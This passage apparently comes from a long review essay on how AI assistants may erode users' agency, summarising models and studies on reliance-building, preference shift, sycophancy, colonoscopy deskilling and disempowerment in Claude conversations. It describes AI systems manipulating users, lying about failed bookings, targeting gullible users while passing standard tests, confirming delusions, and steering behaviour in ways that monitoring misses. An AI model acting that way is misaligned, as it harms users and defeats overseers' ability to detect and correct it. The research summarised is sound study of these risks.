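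Oberman's example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. The first reliance-building message costs 0.1 and raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. With discounting, all the later rounds together count as γ/(1 − γ) rounds. The message pays for itself if 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) is more than 0.1, which requires γ to be above 10/11, or about 0.909. The general formula for this threshold is

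γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

A system with γ = 0.95 is above the threshold, but it still needs enough rounds to make up for the initial loss. Suppose the person's reliance returns to zero at the end of each session. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 rounds after the first message count as 9.73 rounds after discounting, so the system gains 0.097 and loses 0.1. One more round raises the gain to 0.102. The best policy therefore builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15.

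Without resets, the system keeps building reliance until the gain from another message no longer exceeds the loss of 0.1 from sending it. At influence ε, another message adds 0.01(1 − ε) to approval in each later round. For γ = 0.95, the later rounds count as 19, so the system stops when 0.01(1 − ε) × 19 falls to 0.1, which happens at ε ≈ 0.474. Since ε after k messages is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, this takes 64 messages. For γ = 0.99, the later rounds count as 99, and the system stops when ε is just under 0.90. This takes 229 messages, or less than eight months at one message a day.

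| Discount factor | Reliance-building messages | Final influence ε | Approval per round afterwards | Value she can guarantee per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 0.474 | 1.474 | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 0.900 | 1.900 | 0.100 |

The three rows have the same reward and differ only in the system's patience. Approval drops to 0.9 when the system starts building reliance, returns to its old level after 11 messages, and keeps rising. A company watching approval would see a brief dip followed by a long improvement. In this example, every gain in approval from reliance comes with an equal fall in what the user can guarantee herself. Oberman points out that monitoring for power-seeking would miss this policy because each step looks benign.

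The example depends heavily on its numbers. If a tenth or more of the person's reliance faded each round, the threshold would reach 1 and the system would never gain by building reliance, however patient it was. At the other extreme, if sending reliance-building messages didn't lower the system's immediate reward, the threshold would be zero and even an impatient system would lose nothing by sending them. The choir assistant is probably closer to this case. Its easy suggestions already get higher ratings the same evening, so if pleasant evenings also make the singer more likely to accept the next suggestion, her reliance grows as a side effect of ordinary training.

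OpenAI's plan to reduce sycophancy includes giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. In Oberman's model, this amounts to making the system more patient (a higher γ), which could push it over the threshold at which building dependence becomes worthwhile. A long-term measure would avoid this only if it could distinguish users who are satisfied because the advice is good from users who have stopped questioning it.

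Oberman does not measure α. He cites research on sycophancy as evidence of the incentive, but that research mainly shows that people like agreeable answers, not that dependent users rate the same answer more highly. Some heavy users might become more critical instead. If α were zero, training a system for approval would give it no incentive to sacrifice anything to increase reliance. His theorem also describes the best possible policy for the given reward, which real training may not find.

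### Checks, caps and resets

A safety team might test the assistant before release, find that users follow its advice only 5% of the time, and certify that no single message can change a user's behaviour by more than her current level of reliance. Oberman shows that this guarantee is empty because no message could ever break it. One message cannot change the behaviour of a user who follows advice 5% of the time by more than 5%, and if she later follows it 90% of the time, the limit rises to 90%.

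The measurement of 5% was accurate on the day of the test, but the system's later messages change the value being measured. Oberman proves that nobody can use the initial measurement to promise a limit on the eventual loss without knowing how long the relationship will last and how patient the system is. In his example, a tester who promised that users would keep at least half of their guaranteed value would be wrong for every γ above about 0.952. Examining messages more strictly doesn't solve the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the user was going to do anyway. The theorem shows that a single check before release cannot rule out a large loss, though it doesn't show that the loss will be large for every product.

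Oberman then considers a cap, a limit on influence that the system cannot change by anything it says. For example, a rule that the assistant must stay silent every second Thursday would hold ε for Thursdays at one half or below, as long as the singer decides for herself on the silent ones. In the repeated choice between rehearsal and television, a cap limits her loss in each round to the same fraction of that round's value. Decisions with lasting consequences are harder to protect, because one bad step can spoil all the later ones. Oberman's general bound on the total loss is the cap divided by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 5%, the bound is 5 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.95, the same cap gives a bound of 20 out of a possible 20, which gives no protection. Even with a cap, the system still has an incentive to build reliance up to the limit.

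A memory reset returns ε to a low level at regular intervals. If the intervals are short enough, the system gains nothing overall from building reliance, which is why the 15-round session in the example is safe. But the safe length depends on how fast messages build reliance. With η = 0.1 instead of 0.01, the system would make up the loss from its first message by the third round, so only sessions of one or two rounds would be safe. A reset also doesn't limit influence within a session if the system builds reliance for another reason, such as having learned to do so under different conditions.

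Resets also have a practical weakness, because the singer keeps her habit of asking the assistant what to do even after a company erases the assistant's memory of her. Oberman's model allows for this by letting ε return to a level above zero after each reset. That level could be high for a user who has trusted the assistant for years, and the reset would then achieve little.

Neither caps nor resets undo what the system has already brought about. Oberman demonstrates this with a world with one good state and one bad state that nobody can leave. Suppose the singer follows 5% of the assistant's suggestions, the most the cap allows, and every week the assistant suggests that she give up her place in the choir for good. The chance that she has left is 51% after 14 weeks and 93% after a year, and a reset would not give her place back. Oberman concludes that caps and resets need to be in place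 from the day a system is released.

Even a cap set from outside might not stay independent of AI influence, because the officials or managers who set it probably use AI advice themselves, as Oberman notes. His result covers only one person's relationship with one system. Both measures also make a good system less useful, since a cap limits helpful influence along with harmful influence, and a reset discards knowledge that improves the system's help.

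### What the model leaves out

The guarantee is a worst-case measure, so it falls even when the system only helps. Oberman therefore adds a credit for actual help. His index of disempowerment is the loss from past steering, plus the lost guarantee, minus the benefit of getting better advice than the worst case. Suppose a system has gained an influence of 0.9 and uses it only to recommend what the singer would have chosen anyway. She goes to every rehearsal and gets the full value of 1 per round. Her guarantee is 0.1, but the credit is 0.9, so the index is zero. She still could not resist if the system's behaviour changed. The theory of non-domination addresses whether this exposure is a harm in itself. It holds that people subject to unchecked power are unfree even when its holder uses it kindly.

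The model uses one number for a person's reliance in every area of life, although real people trust an assistant with their spelling long before they trust it with their savings. Her reliance depends on how engaging the messages are, not on whether the advice turns out well. Oberman left out the quality of the advice because he wanted guarantees that hold however good or bad it is, but this omits one of the main ways people protect themselves, which is to stop listening to a bad adviser.

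The model also leaves out a very common use of advice, which is to learn from it without following it. A driver who sees an unexpected turn on the screen may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. In Oberman's main results, the person either obeys or acts as if she had heard nothing. He shows that someone who can learn from the messages keeps at least as large a guarantee, so his figures may overstate her loss. The difference disappears if ε reaches 1, because she then never acts on her own conclusions.

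Two omissions have the opposite effect. The person's wants and her skill at acting alone both stay fixed, though the scenario depends on her wants changing. Oberman expects skill to decline with disuse, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore it.

Oberman's argument avoids one weakness of earlier theorems about AI and power. Those theorems averaged over many possible goals and showed that most of them favour keeping options open, but critics replied that the result depended on how the average was taken. Oberman assumes only the goal of approval, which is close to what companies train for. He therefore can't draw conclusions about how common the behaviour would be among systems with other goals.

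### Systems that do what people intend

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system can narrow people's choices even without a faulty goal. Many researchers call a system safe if it does what people intend. Mitelut and colleagues object that people's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which include any powerful system they use. A system rewarded for satisfying people can find better ways to satisfy them or make them easier to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues expect it to do the second, which is easier, unless designers count agency separately from satisfaction.

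They also doubt that people would notice the loss of control. According to one leading theory, people feel in control when the result of an action matches what their brain predicted. This is a good way to tell whether you or someone else moved your arm, but it can't detect that someone else influenced your goal. When the singer reaches for the remote control and the television comes on, she feels that she decided how to spend her evening, which is true in one sense.

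Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the future availability of worthwhile goals that a person can achieve. They add up the value of these goals and apply an extra penalty whenever an action makes one of them less achievable, so that a large gain in comfort cannot simply cancel the loss of a goal such as the choir. A safe system would maximise this total alongside the person's approval.

Mitelut and colleagues designed simulations to show how a person's options disappear even when the system is truthful and knows what the person values. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that yield equal rewards in the long run, and her valuations of them drift at random. Over 10,000 steps she continues to use all four. The researchers then add an adviser that recommends the action it calculates to be best and slightly raises her valuation of it. Each nudge is 1/200 as strong as the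 random influences, yet by the end she chooses a single action almost every time. Her total reward is much higher than without the adviser.

Small nudges can have a large effect when they all push in the same direction. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 add up to 50, while 10,000 random pushes of typical size 1 mostly cancel and add up to only about 100. Each nudge also makes the recommended action more valuable to the person, which makes it a better recommendation next time. When Mitelut and colleagues gave the adviser only the person's original values, she still lost options, though less severely. Setting a fixed limit on how far any action's value could fall kept her options open, a result they call trivial.

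The simulation shows that a weak but persistent influence can outweigh a strong random one. Mitelut and colleagues built that influence into the program, so the result doesn't show that real assistants have it. Their formal argument defines agency and proposes an objective, but no theorem supports their claim that systems of this kind will necessarily converge on agency loss. The argument is most useful as a warning that fixing the same-day rating might not be enough to protect the singer's range of choices.

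In answering five objections, they concede that protecting agency would not solve the technical problem of making a system pursue any goal faithfully, and that their proposal is only high-level. Calculating how each action affects everyone's future options may be impossible, so they suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a list of things to protect. They answer the objection that such calculations are unrealistic and would slow AI down by saying that people already consider one another's freedom in everyday life, but they admit that they have no real solution to the slowdown.

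Another objection is that AI cannot talk people out of hunger, sleep or the need for company. Mitelut and colleagues partly agree, but they think a system could meet these needs minimally while people gave up control of everything else, an outcome they call domestication. The last objection is that giving up some powers in exchange for safety is a normal part of social life. They agree, but ask who would be entitled to make that exchange for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all agency to a technology that keeps changing could ever be safe.

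A reader of the online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* raised a sixth objection, which seems harder to answer. The reader argued that people value having several good options and choosing among them by their own reasoning, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn to preserve those options. Mitelut replied that values are flexible, and that a system balancing agency against many other values would gradually trade it away. Who is right depends on whether the system learns people's values once, before it begins to influence them, or keeps learning from people it has already changed.

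### Evidence on lost skill

Research on automation distinguishes automation bias from deskilling. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment while using it. Deskilling is a decline in what people can do without the machine. In Oberman's terms, automation bias is a high ε, while deskilling reduces the value of the rounds in which a person acts alone. Deskilling therefore adds to the loss from automation bias. If the singer's influence coefficient is 0.474 and she has also become a fifth worse at making her own plans, the value she can guarantee falls from 0.526 to about 0.42.

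The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

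Because the study was not a randomised experiment, the patients, the season or something else at the centres may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London advised caution about concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The researchers themselves concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection, as HMP Global Learning Network reported. One of them, Marcin Romańczyk, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance was part of the explanation, according to Fortune (2025). The Fortune article compared this with earlier evidence that aviation professionals rely too much on automation.

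Experienced doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth in only three months, so a change of habit could explain the drop better than a loss of knowledge. Doctors who expect a marker to appear on the screen may search less actively, and some may carry this habit over to procedures without markers. Some indirect support comes from an eye-tracking study, which found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used the software.

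A larger Norwegian trial did not find lasting deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a different measure from the Polish one.

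| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Once the software was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Six of the 13 doctors ended below their starting rate, five ended above it and two stayed about the same, roughly as expected by chance.

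Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when their unassisted detection fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Several of the less experienced doctors performed only a few procedures in the last phase, and the practice this group gained throughout the trial could have hidden a loss of skill.

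Training with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned with the software later performed better without it than conventionally trained doctors, but their retrospective comparison included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature on clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

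This evidence gives limited support to the third step of the scenario. It suggests that working with an AI system can change how people perform without it, and that the change may reverse once the system is gone. The singer in the choir case still has her assistant, so she has no period without it in which to recover. Her situation is also harder to measure, because doctors agree that a missed adenoma is an error, but there is no agreed standard for how she should spend her Thursdays.

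### Ordinary delegation

People often delegate decisions, and most of this is harmless. A woman who gives her tax return to an accountant follows the accountant's advice almost every time, so her ε for tax is close to 1 and her guarantee, in Oberman's sense, is close to zero. Few people would say that she has lost her agency. She knows what she has handed over and why. Her aim is clear, she can ask another accountant to check the figures, and the tax office will eventually tell her about serious mistakes. She may never learn to complete the form herself, but she may prefer to spend her time on other things.

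Losing the ability to do a task matters little if others can still do it and the person relying on them can tell whether they have done it well. Much of what the singer's assistant does is like this. If it pays a bill twice, the error appears on her bank statement, and she can correct it without any special skill. In colonoscopy, a hospital might reasonably accept some decline in doctors' unassisted skill if the software improved overall results and was always available, though the hospital would need a plan for software failures.

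A person can also use advice heavily and still decide for herself. If the singer asks for three ways to spend Thursday, with reasons for each, and then chooses a fourth, the assistant has informed her without making the decision. The number of questions she asks is therefore a poor measure of lost control. A better measure would be how often she reaches a different conclusion from the assistant's, and whether the outcome then differs too.

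Her savings plan is more worrying than her bills, because she may not discover for thirty years that it was too cautious or too risky, and by then she can't start again. In the meantime, an independent adviser could at least compare it with other plans. She has no similar way to check her vote, because she can't see how the losing parties would have governed.

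## How people's wants and judgments change

Oberman's model keeps the singer's wants fixed, but the hidden-dictator scenario depends on people's wants changing. A system trained to satisfy people can perform better if their wants change, because people are easier to satisfy when they want what the system already provides.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives an early account of this incentive. Suppose a news site scores its recommender system by how well it predicts readers' clicks. The system can improve its score as the site's owners intended, by learning more about what readers like. It can also make readers more predictable, by showing them one kind of story until they want little else, or by driving away those whose tastes are hard to guess. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that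 an algorithm changes the data it will later receive.

A system trained only on the reward for its present action may never learn to seek a benefit that arrives later, even if the incentive exists. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple choice, in which one action gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A system trained only on immediate reward should take the half point every time, and with ordinary training it usually did. Krueger's team then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The systems now often gave up the half point, although the reward hadn't changed. Those that happened to give it up had higher scores when they were compared, so they were copied more often. A company might produce a similar effect by running several versions of an assistant for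 months and keeping the one with the happiest users.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which every recommended article increased the reader's interest in similar articles. Population-based training improved the predictions faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so weaker systems apparently couldn't exploit their influence on readers' interests. Because the drift was built into the simulation, the result shows only that a change in training method can increase it. The researchers tried to prevent the increase by repeatedly moving each system to a different group of users, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

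### Whose wants count

If an assistant can change what someone wants, its designers have to decide which of her wants it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical framework for this choice. Standard methods score a system's actions with one fixed reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. At step t, the world is in state s and the system takes action a. The next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state both depend on that action:

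(s(t+1), θ(t+1)) ~ T(· | s(t), θ(t), a(t)),

where T gives the probability of each outcome. The reward R_θ then says how much an event is worth to a person in state θ, and the same event may be worth something quite different to her in another state. Carroll and colleagues call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach.

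In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially values being shown them at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. The choir case has the same structure. Suppose the singer judges whole seasons rather than single evenings, and values them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | A season of choir | A season of television |
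|---|---|---|
| While she loves singing | 6 | 2 |
| Once she has settled into television | 1 | 8 |

The assistant has ten seasons to plan. Without it, she would stay in the choir, but one season of television permanently changes what she wants. Judged by her wants at the start, ten seasons of choir are worth 60 and ten of television are worth 20. Judged by her wants at the end, television is worth more, because she would value her ten seasons at 80 if she had watched television and at 60 if she had stayed in the choir. Television is also worth more if each season is judged by her wants when it begins. The first season is then worth 2 and the other nine are worth 8 each, for a total of 74, compared with 60 for the choir.

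The length of the plan matters too. If each season is scored by the wants she has at the time, television scores lower than the alternative over two seasons, the same over three, and higher over four or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified world with only two possible sets of wants and no chance events. If a shift in wants is permanent and leaves the person more satisfied on average than she could otherwise have been, a system that adds up her satisfaction at each moment will cause the shift, provided it plans far enough ahead.

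Of the eight rules Carroll and colleagues compared, existing training methods come closest to the two that favour television. Recommender systems trained on engagement over time add up people's reactions at each moment. In RLHF, people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected them.

| Which wants the rule counts | Choice for the singer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Television | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
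| Those she has at the end | Television | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| Those she has at the start | Choir | Can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | Choir | Gives up on helping her develop beyond that |
| Those she has at each moment, but the system may not influence them | Choir | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Those she has now, ignoring the future | Choir | Misses harm that arrives later |
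| One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Designers must decide what she should want |
| All the wants she could come to have, each of which must find the plan at least as good as no system | Choir | Often permits only inaction |

A second case shows a problem with the rules that choose the choir. A man spends his evenings watching television and values a season of it at 6. He would value his first season in a choir at only 2, but he would come to love singing and value later seasons at 8, while the value he places on television would drop to 1. The numbers are the same as the singer's with the activities swapped. A rule that stops the assistant from talking the singer out of the choir therefore stops it from inviting him to join one, which most people would regard as harmless and even kind. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. Someone can retell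 his story to make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics, so no one can identify the good cases from the mathematics alone.

Some of the protective rules can also fail in the opposite direction, by holding people to wants they no longer have. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves his initial wants encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and finds that he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

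An assistant that ignores the future protects the singer only while her immediate judgment favours the choir. Her same-evening ratings already favour television, so an assistant that considered only tonight would also steer her away from rehearsals. Similarly, a misleading headline gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later, so a system that looked further ahead would avoid clickbait. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people in slower ways and benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

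Requiring every version of a person to agree looks like the safest rule. It would let the assistant find the singer a quicker bus to rehearsals, since neither version of her would object. But it would forbid both the television plan and the man's invitation, because in each case the person's original self loses from the change. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed this rule, accept that it may often permit nothing.

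Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly what people want and how their wants will change, so better measurement wouldn't solve the problem. One obvious answer is to ask the singer in advance which changes she would welcome. She might be happy to discover new music but not want to drift out of the choir. The framework has no direct way to express such wishes about one's own wants, which the paper lists as a limitation. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

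### Learning, persuasion and influence

People's wants change all the time without AI, so a change in the singer doesn't prove that the assistant caused it. She might have left the choir anyway after having a child or moving house. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if the likely path of her cognitive states differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. To apply this test, researchers would need to know how similar people develop without the assistant, which becomes hard to find out once nearly everyone uses it.

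The test establishes who caused a change, but not whether the change was bad. It gives the same result for a teacher who gives a pupil a love of chemistry and a system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Krueger and colleagues make a related distinction in a footnote. They want to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences, but not to give it an incentive to preserve them, because people should be able to change their minds after hearing good arguments or evidence.

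Kinds of influence differ in why a system sends a message and what the person can do with it. If the assistant tells the singer that her choir has lost its conductor and will probably close, she can phone a friend, confirm it, and start to lose interest because of something she has learned. If the assistant argues that rehearsals leave her exhausted and she would be happier at home, it is trying to persuade her, but she can still answer that she likes being exhausted in that way. In the original case, the assistant suggests the choir less often, which gives her no claim to check and no argument to reject. It does this because similar suggestions received high ratings, so she would have got the same suggestions whether or not leaving the choir was good for her.

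Many real cases fall somewhere in between. An assistant could give her a sound argument, chosen from a hundred because it persuades people like her. Each fact in it might be true, and she could check them all, but she would never see the less persuasive arguments for the other side.

### Models trained on simulated users

The incentive would be less worrying if current training methods were too crude to find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see what they would learn. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. The same model also played the users, except that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the ratings in the advice conversations described below.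 The researchers created 128,000 opening situations in 28 smaller settings, which fell into four groups:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and rated the model higher if it encouraged them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did it, they enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation higher.
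- In political conversations, users wanted the model to agree with them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four groups and became more extreme as training continued. The models encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. The advice conversations are closest to the singer's case, because the users had not yet decided what they wanted. The trained model left out the risks and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead, which brought it better ratings.

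Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which most users gave sensible ratings. A minority, whose background descriptions presented them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could earn the highest total reward only by treating the two groups differently. The same targeting emerged when the researchers marked the group in ways other than describing them as gullible.

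A company that tested such a model on typical users would therefore find little wrong with it. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Training often made no difference to the scores, and it made none for the model trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

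When Williams and colleagues let one of the models reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This doesn't show that the model believed what it wrote, because written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reaches an answer. But an investigator who reads the reasoning might find apparent concern for the user and no plan to manipulate anyone.

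These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The results show that ordinary training can find such rewards even when only 2% of users offer them, but not how many real users do. Training also covered only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The evidence for slow influence over years, which the scenario requires, is therefore much weaker than the evidence for quick influence within a conversation.

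### Flattery and borrowed opinions

Experiments show that a short exchange with a model can change people's judgment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done. In response to requests for personal advice, the models did so about 50% more often than people did. The paper also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models on average told 51% of them that they were not.

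Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to see how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or not. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, and the table compares those who got flattering answers with those who didn't.

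| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. These results held when the researchers accounted for personality, age and attitudes to AI, so the effect wasn't limited to unusually gullible people. One possible reason is that the flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

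Higher trust and the wish to return are necessary for reliance to grow in Oberman's model, but neither proves that people will rely on an AI model for years. The experiments measured intentions immediately after one exchange, and nobody checked whether the participants later apologised. Each experiment also compared flattering answers with critical ones, so part of the difference may come from the critical answers making people more doubtful. The smaller effect for people's own conflicts is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

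A model can also change people's opinions while helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

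This can happen without any company choosing a side. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even models that seem neutral have systematic political and moral leanings, and that any assistant has to select which arguments and examples to suggest. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in AI-assisted writing, cites evidence that longer suggestions may have more influence on the opinions people express. It also notes that some attitudes, such as implicit biases, are hard to change lastingly, while weaker ones change more easily. A view on social media is probably easier to shift than a love of singing, so these results may apply more to how the singer votes than to how she spends her Thursdays.

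AI writing help can also misrepresent people whose opinions haven't changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how using AI to write changes readers' impressions of writers and their opinions. If the singer sends a message that the assistant drafted, her friends may think she cares less about the choir than she does, and they might stop asking her to come back.

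### Real conversations

The largest study of everyday use comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for three kinds of distortion:

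- Reality distortion affects beliefs. In mild cases Claude fails to correct a small factual error, and in severe cases it confirms a delusion or invents information.
- Value judgment distortion affects what a person considers right or important. In mild cases she occasionally asks for Claude's opinion, and in severe cases she systematically leaves moral judgments to it.
- Action distortion affects what she does. In mild cases she asks for direction on minor decisions, such as whether to send a message now, and in severe cases she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

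To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. A small Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
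| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would amount to about 76,000 of them daily. The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

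When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually agreed too readily with what they already suspected and seldom invented something new. Some users believed that relatives or the police were secretly persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In the conversations about values, it often judged people it knew only from the user's account, for example by calling a partner toxic. Distorted actions mostly involved Claude writing complete scripts for personal messages, which users apparently sent with few or no changes. Users rarely pushed back. They had usually asked for the verdict or the script, so Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgment.

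The researchers found signs of actual distortion in a small number of conversations. About 0.048% contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. After sending messages that Claude had drafted, some users wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no sign of distorted value judgments in the December sample. However, they looked for expressions of regret or recognition, and someone whose values had shifted might not feel regret.

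Sharma and colleagues studied ratings and trends in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made a judgment that wasn't their own, but stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs. Approval therefore seems to fall once people notice that something went wrong, but people with false beliefs, like the singer, usually don't notice.

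Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, although it stayed below 10% of the rated conversations. People talked more about personal subjects, which explains part of the rise, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued gradually over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have had less reason to rate technical conversations as the models made fewer ordinary mistakes, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

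Training doesn't necessarily make the problem worse, even though users rate these conversations highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the reward model preferred changed the share of disempowering ones very little. A company can apparently weaken the incentive that raw user ratings create by training on other things too, but this reward model did little to discourage disempowering answers.

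The automated ratings can show broad patterns but not precise rates. In a validation test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but an error of one level can still confuse a moderate case with a severe one. Severe distortions of beliefs are so rare that if Claude wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the severe cases it found would be false alarms. The initial screening, however, missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Other assistants may have quite different rates.

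The study's most important limitation for the hidden-dictator scenario is that it looked at each conversation separately. It could not follow a person over time, compare what she wanted before and after, or find out what she would have wanted without Claude. Suppose the singer asks the assistant what to do on Thursday, accepts its suggestion of dinner and a television series, and thanks it. Even if she did the same on the next hundred Thursdays, each conversation would count as mild at most under the study's system.

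## How one fault spreads and becomes hard to reverse

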